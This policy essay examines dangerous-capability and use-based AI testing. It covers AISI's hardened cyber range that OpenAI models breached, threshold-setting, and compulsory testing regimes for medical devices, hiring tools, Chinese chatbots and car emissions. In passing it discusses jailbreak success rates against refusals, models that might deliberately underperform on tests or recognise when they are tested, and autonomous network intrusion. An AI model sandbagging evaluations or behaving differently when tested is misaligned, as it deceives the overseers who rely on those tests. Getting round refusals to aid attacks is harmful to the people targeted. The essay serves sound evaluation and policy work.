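AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, describes a test of three OpenAI models' ability to attack networks. The test used a cyber range, which is a simulated network for practice attacks. In earlier ranges, AISI's staff had planted a series of weaknesses for the model to find. They planted none in the new range, called Zero Energy, and had security specialists review its defences.

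AISI's cyber range represents a fictional company that does commercially sensitive research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes separate corporate, management and research areas, with controls on internal traffic and software that monitors individual machines for attacks. Each model started on an attacker's computer with no login details and was told to gain administrative control of the research area, with no further help.

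Mathur reports the number of successful runs in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and Help Net Security reports the times and costs.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The fastest run cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the defences, tested them and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

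Several features made the range easier to attack than a well-defended company. No security team was watching, and AISI had switched off one of Windows' usual protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. A set-up mistake also let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. The next version will correct this and test attacks that start outside the network separately from those that start inside. AISI had also disabled the models' own safeguards.

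However, AISI thinks that better tools, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could all improve on these results. AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so this was a practical task and not an uplift study. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of UK companies on their own. That seems fair, since many companies are less careful than the fictional one.

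### What a run of failures proves

GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy. A clean result like that rules out a high success rate, but it can't rule out a low one. If a model's true chance of success on each attempt is p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails n times in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a model fails a task in all 60 attempts. If its true success rate were 5 per cent, the chance of this would be 0.95⁶⁰, or a little under 5 per cent. Testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 5 per cent, but they can't say that it is zero. When every attempt fails, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.

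A model with a true success rate of 1 per cent on a dangerous task would fail all 60 attempts in a test more than half the time. But an attacker who could make 100 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once, so the model could pass the test and still be very useful to a persistent criminal.

To bring the upper limit down to 1 per cent, testers need about 300 failures in a row. At $168 a run, the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra, 300 runs of Zero Energy would cost about $50,000, which is little for a large developer. Doing the same with human participants would be impractical. More attempts reduce only the uncertainty due to chance. If the model had poor tools, 300 failures don't show that it would also fail with better ones.

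A few attempts are enough to show that a model has a capability if it keeps succeeding. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on that range, so its true success rate there is above about 78 per cent, at the same level of confidence. If Sol, which never succeeded, also had 12 attempts, its true rate could still be as high as 22 per cent.

### The level that triggers safeguards

Before testing, someone has to decide which results call for action. Planned Obsolescence describes an early OpenAI study of biological risk that treated an expert's rating of 8 out of 10 as a sign of increased concern. The researchers admitted that they had chosen the number fairly arbitrarily and that it depended heavily on who did the rating.

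Anthropic defines its thresholds with descriptions instead of scores. Its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, covers help making known weapons, and the higher one, CB-2, covers help making new ones. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had reached the lower threshold but not the higher, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, with some uncertainty.

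In November the company again decided that its new model, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold. Zvi agrees with that decision but objects that nobody outside the company can tell what score would have changed it. The objection is serious for the same reason that a use-case test needs a pass mark set before the results are in. Thresholds described in words have an advantage, because a fixed score can become meaningless when the test gets too easy. But a developer could still state in advance which results would count against it.

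The trigger should also be set well below the dangerous level, because testers may not have drawn out the model's best performance and the next model will probably be better. A single hard test can give little warning. On Zero Energy, for example, Sol succeeded in none of its runs and the Astra models succeeded in every run they completed, so a developer watching only the success rate would have seen no gradual rise. Counting how many steps of an attack a model completes might give earlier warning. This is possible in AISI's earlier ranges, where the weaknesses are arranged in sequence.

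### What the result permits

Developers seldom abandon a model because it reaches a threshold. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company released one model in two forms in November. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Some restriction is clearly reasonable, but so is some access. Help Net Security quotes an engineer at Mozilla who says that the bugs remaining in the Firefox browser have become fewer and subtler with successive Claude models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise advises companies to weigh the benefits to defenders when they set thresholds for cyber risk.

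Once a developer relies on safeguards, testers need to attack the safeguards too. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests of attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting through, someone who tried ten times would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers higher risk, so a test of refusals alone would understate its defences.

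All of this depends on the developer running the model on its own computers. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove the refusals, and no one can recall the copies. Haigh cites AISI's estimate that models with downloadable weights are four to six months behind the frontier, and expects them to match Astra's abilities at network attacks during 2027. A dangerous result on a closed model is therefore also a warning to regulators about open ones.

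### When a model passes the easier tests

Until recently, developers could mostly avoid these difficulties by showing that a model was too weak to be dangerous. A model that did badly on a biology quiz could hardly help anyone make a biological weapon. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported in early 2025 that this argument was becoming harder to make. The biology benchmark LAB-Bench came out in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75 per cent on its questions about faulty laboratory instructions, close to human experts' 79 per cent. The researcher Buck Shlegeris predicted that such arguments would fail within about a year.

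He was roughly right, at least for biology questions. METR reported in February 2026 that leading models beat experts on most biology benchmarks, so the benchmarks can no longer rule out the risk. But the beginners in the laboratory trial mostly failed even though their models had excellent scores. Passing an easy test removes evidence that a model is safe but doesn't show that it is dangerous. Planned Obsolescence points out that most dangerous-capability tests are one-sided in this way.

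Developers have responded by making the tests gradually harder, moving from knowledge to troubleshooting to work in a real laboratory. But a model could become dangerous while experts are still arguing about whether the latest test was realistic enough. Its developer would then have to decide whether to take a very costly step, such as withholding its best product, based on evidence that many experts reject.

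Planned Obsolescence proposes starting from the test that would convince nearly everyone. Researchers would give beginners $50,000 each and perhaps three months to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half of them with AI and half with only the internet. The beginners would have to find the procedure, buy the equipment and get past suppliers' checks on customers. The Active Site trial was a large step in that direction, but it gave participants a laboratory and materials. Even with the full test, experts might disagree about whether to be alarmed if 5 per cent of beginners succeeded, or only if 50 per cent did.

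A model that fails a hard test may still be dangerous. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real companies' networks. Sol's failure there therefore doesn't show that it would fail against a company with old software and weak passwords. Testers need easy tests to rule out danger and hard tests to establish it. If a developer ran only hard tests, a dangerous model could look safe.

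As a compromise, METR proposes that developers keep running quick tests on each model, while researchers run large trials with human participants perhaps twice a year to check whether people are still interpreting the quick tests correctly. Researchers might then discover some months after a release that a model's safeguards were too weak. METR accepts this if the developer can still tighten the safeguards and misuse in the meantime is unlikely. The plan would not work for a model with downloadable weights, which would need its trial before release.

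### The assumptions behind "it cannot do this"

Suppose the developer in the symptom-checker example runs its tests, the model fails them all, and the developer reports that the model can't help anyone attack a network. Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identify three assumptions behind such a claim:

- The testers have considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
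- A model that fails the proxy tasks would also fail at the harmful act.
- The testers have drawn out the model's full ability.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify all three assumptions for misuse by people, because testers can consult experts who know how attackers work and can use versions of the model that the public never gets. They see no way at present to justify the assumptions for a model acting on its own, because it might find a route to harm that no human would think of, or deliberately do badly in the test.

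Developers make further assumptions when they use tests on today's model to decide whether training the next one is safe. They look for precursors, weaker abilities that should appear before the dangerous one. This works only if the precursor does come first, and if enough computation separates the two for testers to notice it in time. No one can predict how much computation will separate them. A developer that treated partial success on Zero Energy as the precursor to full success would need to know whether any model between Sol and Astra had partially succeeded.

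Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulation require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, and that outside experts review the justifications. Developers could withhold details that would help attackers. Tests would go ahead even if nobody could justify the assumptions, but the developer could not then cite the results as evidence that its model was safe. Barnett and Thiergart also want development to stop if the tests reveal unacceptable danger or if the justifications are inadequate.

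The duty to state assumptions would be useful and take little work to meet. AISI's list of caveats about Zero Energy already comes close to meeting it, and a regulator could read such a list without being able to rerun the test. A company that had barely tried to draw out its model's abilities would have to say so.

The duty to stop is much more demanding. Barnett and Thiergart believe that nobody can yet justify the assumptions for models acting on their own, so a strict reading would halt frontier development now, whatever the tests found. Some people would welcome that, but a legislature should decide on it openly, not cause it unintentionally through the details of a testing rule. A looser reading would leave reviewers to judge when a justification is good enough, and they would need to know about as much as the testers about attacking networks or about the model.

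## What happened where tests for a use are already compulsory

The EU has put off its tests of high-risk AI systems until December 2027 at the earliest, so there are no results from them yet, but other regulators started sooner. American makers of AI medical devices must support a stated use with evidence, New York City employers must audit hiring tools for bias, and Chinese companies must test chatbots before offering them to the public. The EU has also tested cars for exhaust pollution for decades, long enough to show how manufacturers adapt when they know exactly what a test contains.

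| Regime | What gets tested | Who runs the test | Measure | Level required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, United States | The device, for the use its maker states | The maker, with review by the regulator | Varies, often sensitivity and specificity | Usually performance comparable to a device already on sale |
| Hiring tools, New York City | The tool, every year | An independent auditor whom the employer hires | Selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity | None |
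| Chatbots, China | The service, before public release | The provider or an outside assessor, with checks by officials | Share of acceptable answers and share of refusals | 90% acceptable answers, plus limits on refusals |
| Car emissions, EU | A sample car of each new type | The maker or a testing company, under a national authority | Pollution per kilometre | A legal limit, with an allowance on the road |

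### Medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends people to use it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, so regulation depends heavily on what the maker claims. A symptom-checker that tells patients whether to go to hospital would very probably count as a medical device. A general chatbot usually doesn't, because its developer doesn't sell it for medical use, even though many people ask it about their health.

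Some software for professionals also falls outside the rules. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* explains that FDA guidance from January 2026 still doesn't treat certain decision-support software as a device, depending partly on whether a health professional can evaluate the output independently. Professionals in a busy hospital may not be able to do that. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic sold it without FDA clearance, and it ran in more than half of US hospitals. It missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18 per cent of all patients.

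Most AI devices that do come under the rules reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) reviewed the public records of all 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by the end of August 2024, and found that 877 had taken this route, which doesn't require a clinical study. The older device may not have had one either, and its maker may since have voluntarily recalled it.

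Separate federal rules require makers to test for the intended use. Until February 2026, these rules called for "testing of production units under actual or simulated use conditions", as quoted in draft guidance that the FDA published in January 2025. An international standard with broadly similar requirements then replaced that wording. But the FDA generally doesn't check compliance with these rules when it reviews a 510(k) application, so the evidence of testing mostly stays in the maker's own files.

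The public records show how little of that proof outsiders can see. Windecker and colleagues sorted the 903 devices by what the FDA's summaries reported:

| Clinical study in the public summary | Devices |
|---|---|
| Randomised | 12 |
| Prospective, not randomised | 41 |
| Retrospective | 193 |
| Study reported, design not stated | 259 |
| Summary stated that there was no study | 218 |
| No information | 180 |

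A retrospective study runs the device on stored records, such as old X-rays. A prospective study follows new patients as they arrive, so it can reveal problems with how staff take the images or respond to the results. Only 53 devices, about 6 per cent, had a study described as prospective in the summary. The true number may be higher, because the summaries left out the design of more than half the studies. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* also found some prospective data for 53 devices, out of 691 cleared through 2023, and a randomised trial for six.

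Abulibdeh and colleagues counted differently and got a lower figure. They searched for registered trials linked to the 1,357 AI devices authorised by 5 December 2025 and found 34, four of which they class as retrospective in their table. Three of the 34 measured something that matters directly to patients, such as survival or the ability to function, and 28 measured accuracy or another stand-in for health.

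The title of that paper claims more than its method can support. A maker may have run trials that it never registered, and not every FDA summary was available in full. Some devices also don't need a trial of survival. Software that measures the size of an organ on a scan can reasonably be tested on stored scans, and Abulibdeh and colleagues did not sort devices by risk or compare them with devices that contain no AI. Even so, the combined counts make it hard to argue that American law has produced much public evidence of how these products perform in ordinary care. The number of products keeps growing, and the FDA's list had 1,614 entries in September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026).

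It is harder to establish whether the missing studies matter. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices to recall records and found that makers had recalled 60. Devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for the type of company, the medical field and the period of clearance. About 43 per cent of recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

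Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar raw difference in the set of 903 devices. Makers had recalled 7.8 per cent of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6 per cent of those with one. But the recall rate was also 12.1 per cent for products that combine software with hardware, compared with 2.1 per cent for software alone. After adjusting for such differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical radiology device with hardware had a 4.9 per cent chance of being recalled within a year if it had no clinical study, and a 3.7 per cent chance if it had one. The uncertainty ranges for these two estimates overlap almost entirely.

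So a clinical study may prevent some recalls, or more careful companies may both run studies and make better products. The kind of fault involved is more useful for designing tests. The most common problems Ren and colleagues found among recalled devices concerned how people used them, including cases where users did not operate the software as the maker expected. A test on stored records can't reveal such problems because it involves no users.

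The FDA seems to have accepted part of this argument. In its January 2025 draft guidance, it says that validation should cover the device "as utilized by users". It recommends test data from different places than the training data, results for subgroups of patients, and a record of any difference between the version tested and the version sold. It also suggests that at least three clinical sites in different parts of the US may be appropriate. These recommendations aren't binding, and the draft is still not final. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency has made finishing it a priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, along with drafting advice on generative AI.

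For generative AI, the FDA has published only a discussion paper, on 18 August 2026. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the agency would assess these products somewhat as medical schools assess doctors, with benchmarks first and then "clinical confirmation". It would test the finished product that patients or doctors use, not just the underlying model. According to the discussion paper, the method would change because reviewers used to rely on a representative sample of a device's inputs and outputs, and a system that accepts any question may have too many of both.

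Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists the methods under consideration for the second stage, which range from running the product on real patients' past questions to full prospective studies. One option is a conversation with a standardised patient, a person who plays a scripted case. Another is shadow deployment, in which the product works alongside staff but nobody acts on its output. The choice matters because simulated patients were a poor guide to real users in the Oxford-led trial.

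Lenz also points out that the FDA wants makers to set acceptance criteria in advance, but the paper doesn't discuss how to work them out for a product whose answers vary. The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, which Lenz says it has been reluctant to do. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice.

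### Hiring tools in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor's main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often. If a tool selects 40 per cent of male applicants and 30 per cent of female applicants, the women's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. If the tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law requires ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

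American discrimination regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign that a selection method deserves a closer look, a convention known as the four-fifths rule. The tool in the example would fall below that threshold, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.75, or 0.3, and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might face a claim under another one.

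The ratio also covers only one property of a hiring tool. Software that picked applicants by lottery would have ratios close to 1 but would be useless for hiring. The rules don't specify what the auditor should examine. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the audit could cover the tool alone, the whole decision process around it, or part of that process. If recruiters mostly ignore the tool's suggestions about women, an audit of the tool alone would miss this.

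Few employers have published an audit or a notice to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023. They spent up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. The sample leaned towards companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent warehouses or restaurants, where screening software could be more or less common.

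Not all of those 95 per cent of employers necessarily broke the law. It applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet that definition, so two companies can use identical software and have different duties because one says its recruiters make the real decision. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Someone who finds no audit on a website therefore can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has one that falls outside the definition, or is ignoring the law. The researchers call this condition "null compliance".

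The published audits look suspiciously good. Only 9 of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but in a companion study, people who work in the audit business said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. *Null Compliance* suggests a reason. A published ratio of 0.7 could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, and for a large employer that may well be a more expensive risk than the penalty for not publishing, which is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

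Readers can learn little about some employers from the audits they posted. The 18 reports included only 13 different documents, because employers that used the same vendor's tool sometimes posted the same one. The rules let employers pool their data if each contributes its own. Auditors could also leave out any group that made up less than 2 per cent of the data, and one-fifth of the ratios were missing for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups. The exclusion has a sound statistical basis, since a ratio based on six people means very little, but it leaves the smallest groups untested.

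Enforcement has been weak. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies on complaints, and candidates who don't know about the tool won't complain about it. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and found enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A newsletter from the comptroller's office, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), explains that the department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit.

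The comptroller's staff also repeated some of the department's checks. According to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*, the department had examined 32 companies and flagged one problem, while the comptroller's team found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. That difference suggests that the low number of recorded violations reflected weak inspections more than employers' compliance. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has agreed to most of the recommendations. Their firm sells bias audits, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement.

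Nobody knows whether the law has reduced discrimination. It may have reduced the use of AI hiring tools, at least in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had stopped using them, and *Null Compliance* reports that one company said it used such tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs. This could be good or bad for applicants. The law doesn't require employers to measure the bias of human recruiters, so there is no impact ratio for decisions made without the software.

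### Chatbots in China

China has the most explicit pass requirement of the AI regimes. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in China have had to complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration if their service could influence public opinion. In February 2024, the country's cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document, TC260-003, that set numerical criteria for the assessment. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it in November 2025 and takes the same approach. The figures below come from the 2024 document.

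The provider first builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The bank must cover 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing such as copying protected work, violations of people's rights such as privacy, and inaccuracy in sensitive services. Each of the 17 risks in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions, and each of the others needs at least 20.

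The provider then draws at least 1,000 questions at random and checks the chatbot's answers. It does this three times, once with human reviewers, once with a keyword search and once with an automated classifier. At least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable each time.

Two further banks of at least 500 questions each test refusals. The first contains questions the chatbot should refuse, and the second contains questions it should answer, including ones about China's political system, history and culture. The provider draws at least 300 questions from each bank, and the chatbot must refuse at least 95 per cent of those from the first and no more than 5 per cent of those from the second. Using both banks is good test design because a chatbot that refused everything would fail the second test. The two tests work like sensitivity and specificity in the symptom-checker example.

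The rules also require sampling of the training data. Reviewers read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable. Software checks at least a tenth of the whole collection, with a required pass rate of 98 per cent.

Because the test questions are drawn at random from a bank, the precision of the results is known. For a chatbot whose true rate of acceptable answers is 90 per cent, the standard error on 1,000 questions is about 0.9 percentage points, so a chatbot well below the 90 per cent pass mark will nearly always fail. A chatbot can still pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, but this doesn't mean that a tenth of ordinary conversations go wrong, because the questions are meant to provoke bad answers.

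A larger weakness is that the provider writes the bank, or hires someone to write it, and may assess itself. It can train the model on questions very like the ones in the test and draw another sample when the first one fails. Officials make this harder by putting their own questions to the chatbot before registration. Even so, the pass rate can depend heavily on who chooses the questions. In July 2024 the *Financial Times* reported a test by researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai in which the best model, from ByteDance, gave compliant answers 66.4 per cent of the time. The Fudan questions were probably harder than a typical company's, so the figure doesn't prove that ByteDance would fail the official test.

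The standard can also leave some dangers almost unaddressed. In September 2025 NIST reported that a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its refusals, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. NIST tested downloaded copies rather than the registered Chinese service, which has extra filters, and an American agency has an interest in the comparison. But the result fits a standard that concentrates on what a chatbot says to ordinary users rather than on how well it resists a determined attacker.

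This test has some features of a use-case test. It applies to the service that the public will use, sets the pass level in advance, and counts two opposite kinds of error. But the "use" is answering the public's questions, and the test has no users, no real tasks and no comparison with what people would do without the chatbot. The fifth group of risks comes closest to a specific use, since it covers services such as medical information and psychological counselling. It contains only two risks, inaccurate content and unreliable content, so a provider could meet the minimum with 40 questions. A symptom-checker might pass them all and still confuse the people who consult it.

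The standard is better described as a compulsory benchmark with a pass mark, which may be enough for its main purpose. The Chinese government mostly wants to control what chatbots say about politics, and a bank of political questions tests this fairly directly. Chinese chatbots decline or deflect many such questions.

### Car emissions in the European Union

Until 2017 the EU's pollution test for cars took place entirely in a laboratory. A driver drove the car on rollers through a fixed 20-minute sequence of speeds while instruments analysed the exhaust. Manufacturers knew the sequence in advance, and they chose and paid the company that ran or witnessed the test.

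Europe cut its limit on nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, from 500 milligrams per kilometre for diesel cars in 2000 to 80 in 2014. New models kept passing the test but emitted much more on the road. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, published measurements from 15 recent diesel cars fitted with portable instruments and driven normally. On average they emitted about seven times the new limit.

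Much of this gap arose without fraud. Engineers tuned the engines for the speeds and temperatures in the test, and some cars reduced their pollution controls in cold weather, which manufacturers defended as necessary to protect the engine. A company that wants to pass a fixed test has a strong incentive to concentrate on what it covers, and so does an AI developer with a published benchmark.

Volkswagen went further by installing software that recognised the laboratory test from clues such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced this in September 2015. The pollution controls worked fully during the test but much less on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

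EU law had banned such "defeat devices" since 2007, but the ban achieved little because the cars met the emissions limits whenever officials tested them, so the approval test could not detect the devices. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference between test and road emissions by driving the cars on public roads with instruments on board. AI evaluators may face a harder version of the problem, since models increasingly recognise tests without being programmed to.

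Since September 2017, new car models in the EU have also had to pass a road test. A driver takes the car through town, countryside and motorway for 90 to 120 minutes while portable equipment measures its emissions. Traffic and weather differ every time, so software has no fixed pattern to recognise. To allow for the equipment's lower precision and manufacturers' need to adapt, the EU at first let cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, or 168 milligrams. It later cut this to 1.43 times, or about 114.

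Later measurements, including some from roadside sensors, showed that diesel cars approved under the road test emit far less nitrogen oxide than those approved shortly before it. The laboratory limit stayed at 80 milligrams throughout, so a stricter limit can't explain the improvement. The scandal, the fines and the falling demand for diesel cars probably helped, but the change of test caused much of the improvement.

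Since September 2020 the EU has also required national authorities to test cars already on sale, at least one for every 40,000 new registrations. The European Commission can run its own checks and impose fines of up to €30,000 per car. New York's hiring law still leaves inspectors largely dependent on what companies choose to disclose, a weakness these powers address.

For carbon dioxide, the EU still relies on laboratory tests of cars. The International Council on Clean Transportation estimated that cars' real emissions exceeded the official figures by about 9 per cent in 2001 and 42 per cent in 2015. The EU began replacing its laboratory test with a more realistic one in 2017. The Commission later collected readings from fuel meters in cars registered in 2021 and found that petrol and diesel cars still emitted about 20 per cent more than their official figures.

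For plug-in hybrids, which can run on a battery or on petrol, the real figure was about three and a half times the official one, mainly because the official calculation assumed that drivers would charge the battery often and do most of their driving on electricity. In practice they charged it much less.

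## Whether a testing duty should attach to the model or to its use

Makers of cars and medical devices sell a finished product for a known purpose, so what they should test is fairly clear. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, so a legislature has to decide whether the testing duty falls on the company that trained the model or on the companies that put it to use. In the symptom-checker example, the choice is between the model's developer and the app's maker. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for each. Some critics think only rules on use make sense, while others worry that such rules would miss the worst dangers.

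### The argument for testing uses

The case for testing uses is that whether AI output does harm depends on what someone does with it. The model can't determine what that will be, because it has little information beyond what its user provides. The company that deploys the model knows more, since it chose the users, the instructions and the setting. It seems to follow that the law should make deployers test their uses and hold them responsible for the results.

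Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, defended the first two premises in *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. Their main example is a phishing email, which might tell someone that a deadline is near and that they need to open an attachment. The text is harmless and the model never sees the malicious attachment, so the only sure way for a model to avoid writing phishing emails is to refuse to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mostly outside the model, for example in software that scans incoming email. They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them.

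*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) argues that rules on models are also hard to draft well. The same model might screen job applicants, draft legal documents and write stories for children. These uses raise different concerns and often share only technical properties, such as the model's size and the computation used to train it, so a rule for all of them tends to be broad but shallow. Companies can also design their products to fall outside a technical definition. When the EU restricted crops altered by recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to causing random mutations with chemicals or radiation, a method the law didn't target and that may be no safer.

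In *The Benchmark Trap*, Jason Branford and Angelie Kraft (2026) base their argument on justice. They argue that a few wealthy, mostly Western institutions create the most influential benchmarks, and that users and smaller research groups have to accept scores they can't contest. They call this "powerlessness", a term from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who counted it as a form of oppression. They want regulators to require evaluation that is local, specific to a use and repeated over time, and to provide places where the people affected can dispute the results.

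For the symptom-checker, this might mean patients help decide how many needless hospital trips are acceptable to catch one emergency. Branford and Kraft say little about who would settle disagreements. Their proposal also works poorly for network attacks, because the victims could live anywhere and nobody knows beforehand who they will be.

### The veto of SB 1047

The argument that a testing duty should attach to a model's use helped defeat a California bill. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to assess before release whether a model could cause or substantially enable critical harm. It would also have required them to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch off models under their control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*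 (2024).

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it covered only the most expensive models and so could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments" and would apply strict standards to even basic functions if a large system performed them.

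These two objections point to different remedies. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the obvious remedy is to select models by what they can do, which requires testing. Only the objection about high-risk environments is a reason to regulate uses. That objection also seems to overstate the burden, since the developer would have assessed the model once, not once for each function. Newsom didn't reject safety rules as such, and wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill* reported that the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, called the veto a setback for "oversight of massive corporations".

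Newsom then asked a group led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill, to propose new guardrails, according to Fortune (2024). The group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends thresholds that fit the aim of the law. A law meant to prevent cyberattacks could select models by how well they find software flaws in tests. If the concern is that too many businesses depend on one model, the law could count commercial users. A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which still selects models by training computation.

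### An argument against both kinds of test

Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who co-founded several AI companies, objects to relying on capabilities at all. In *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, Stoica (2026) argues that everyone is capable of committing a crime, but the law punishes people for the crimes they commit. He would treat tests before release as a baseline and rely mainly on continuous, independent assessment of what AI systems do in the world.

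The comparison with people is weaker than it sounds. Stoica notes that drivers and doctors need basic qualifications before they start. Unlike an AI system, a dangerous person can't be copied a million times overnight. Punishment afterwards also does little about irreversible harm. Stoica's criticism extends to the EU's tests of high-risk systems for their intended purpose, so it is an objection to relying on any test before release, including tests of uses. He is right that such tests can't anticipate everything a system will do, which is a good reason to keep testing after release.

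### The argument for testing models

The case for testing models also has three premises. Some abilities are dangerous whatever use a company declares. Only the developer can test the model with its refusals switched off and retrain it if the results are bad. And many people who intend harm would ignore any rule on use, so a criminal planning to attack a hospital's network would not have that use tested first.

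Narayanan and Kapoor's argument conflicts with this less than the title of their essay suggests. A security specialist hired to probe a company's network may send a model the same requests as a criminal would, so no test can show that the model will help only the specialist. A test can still measure how much the model would help the criminal, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend such tests as an early warning of new things attackers can do.

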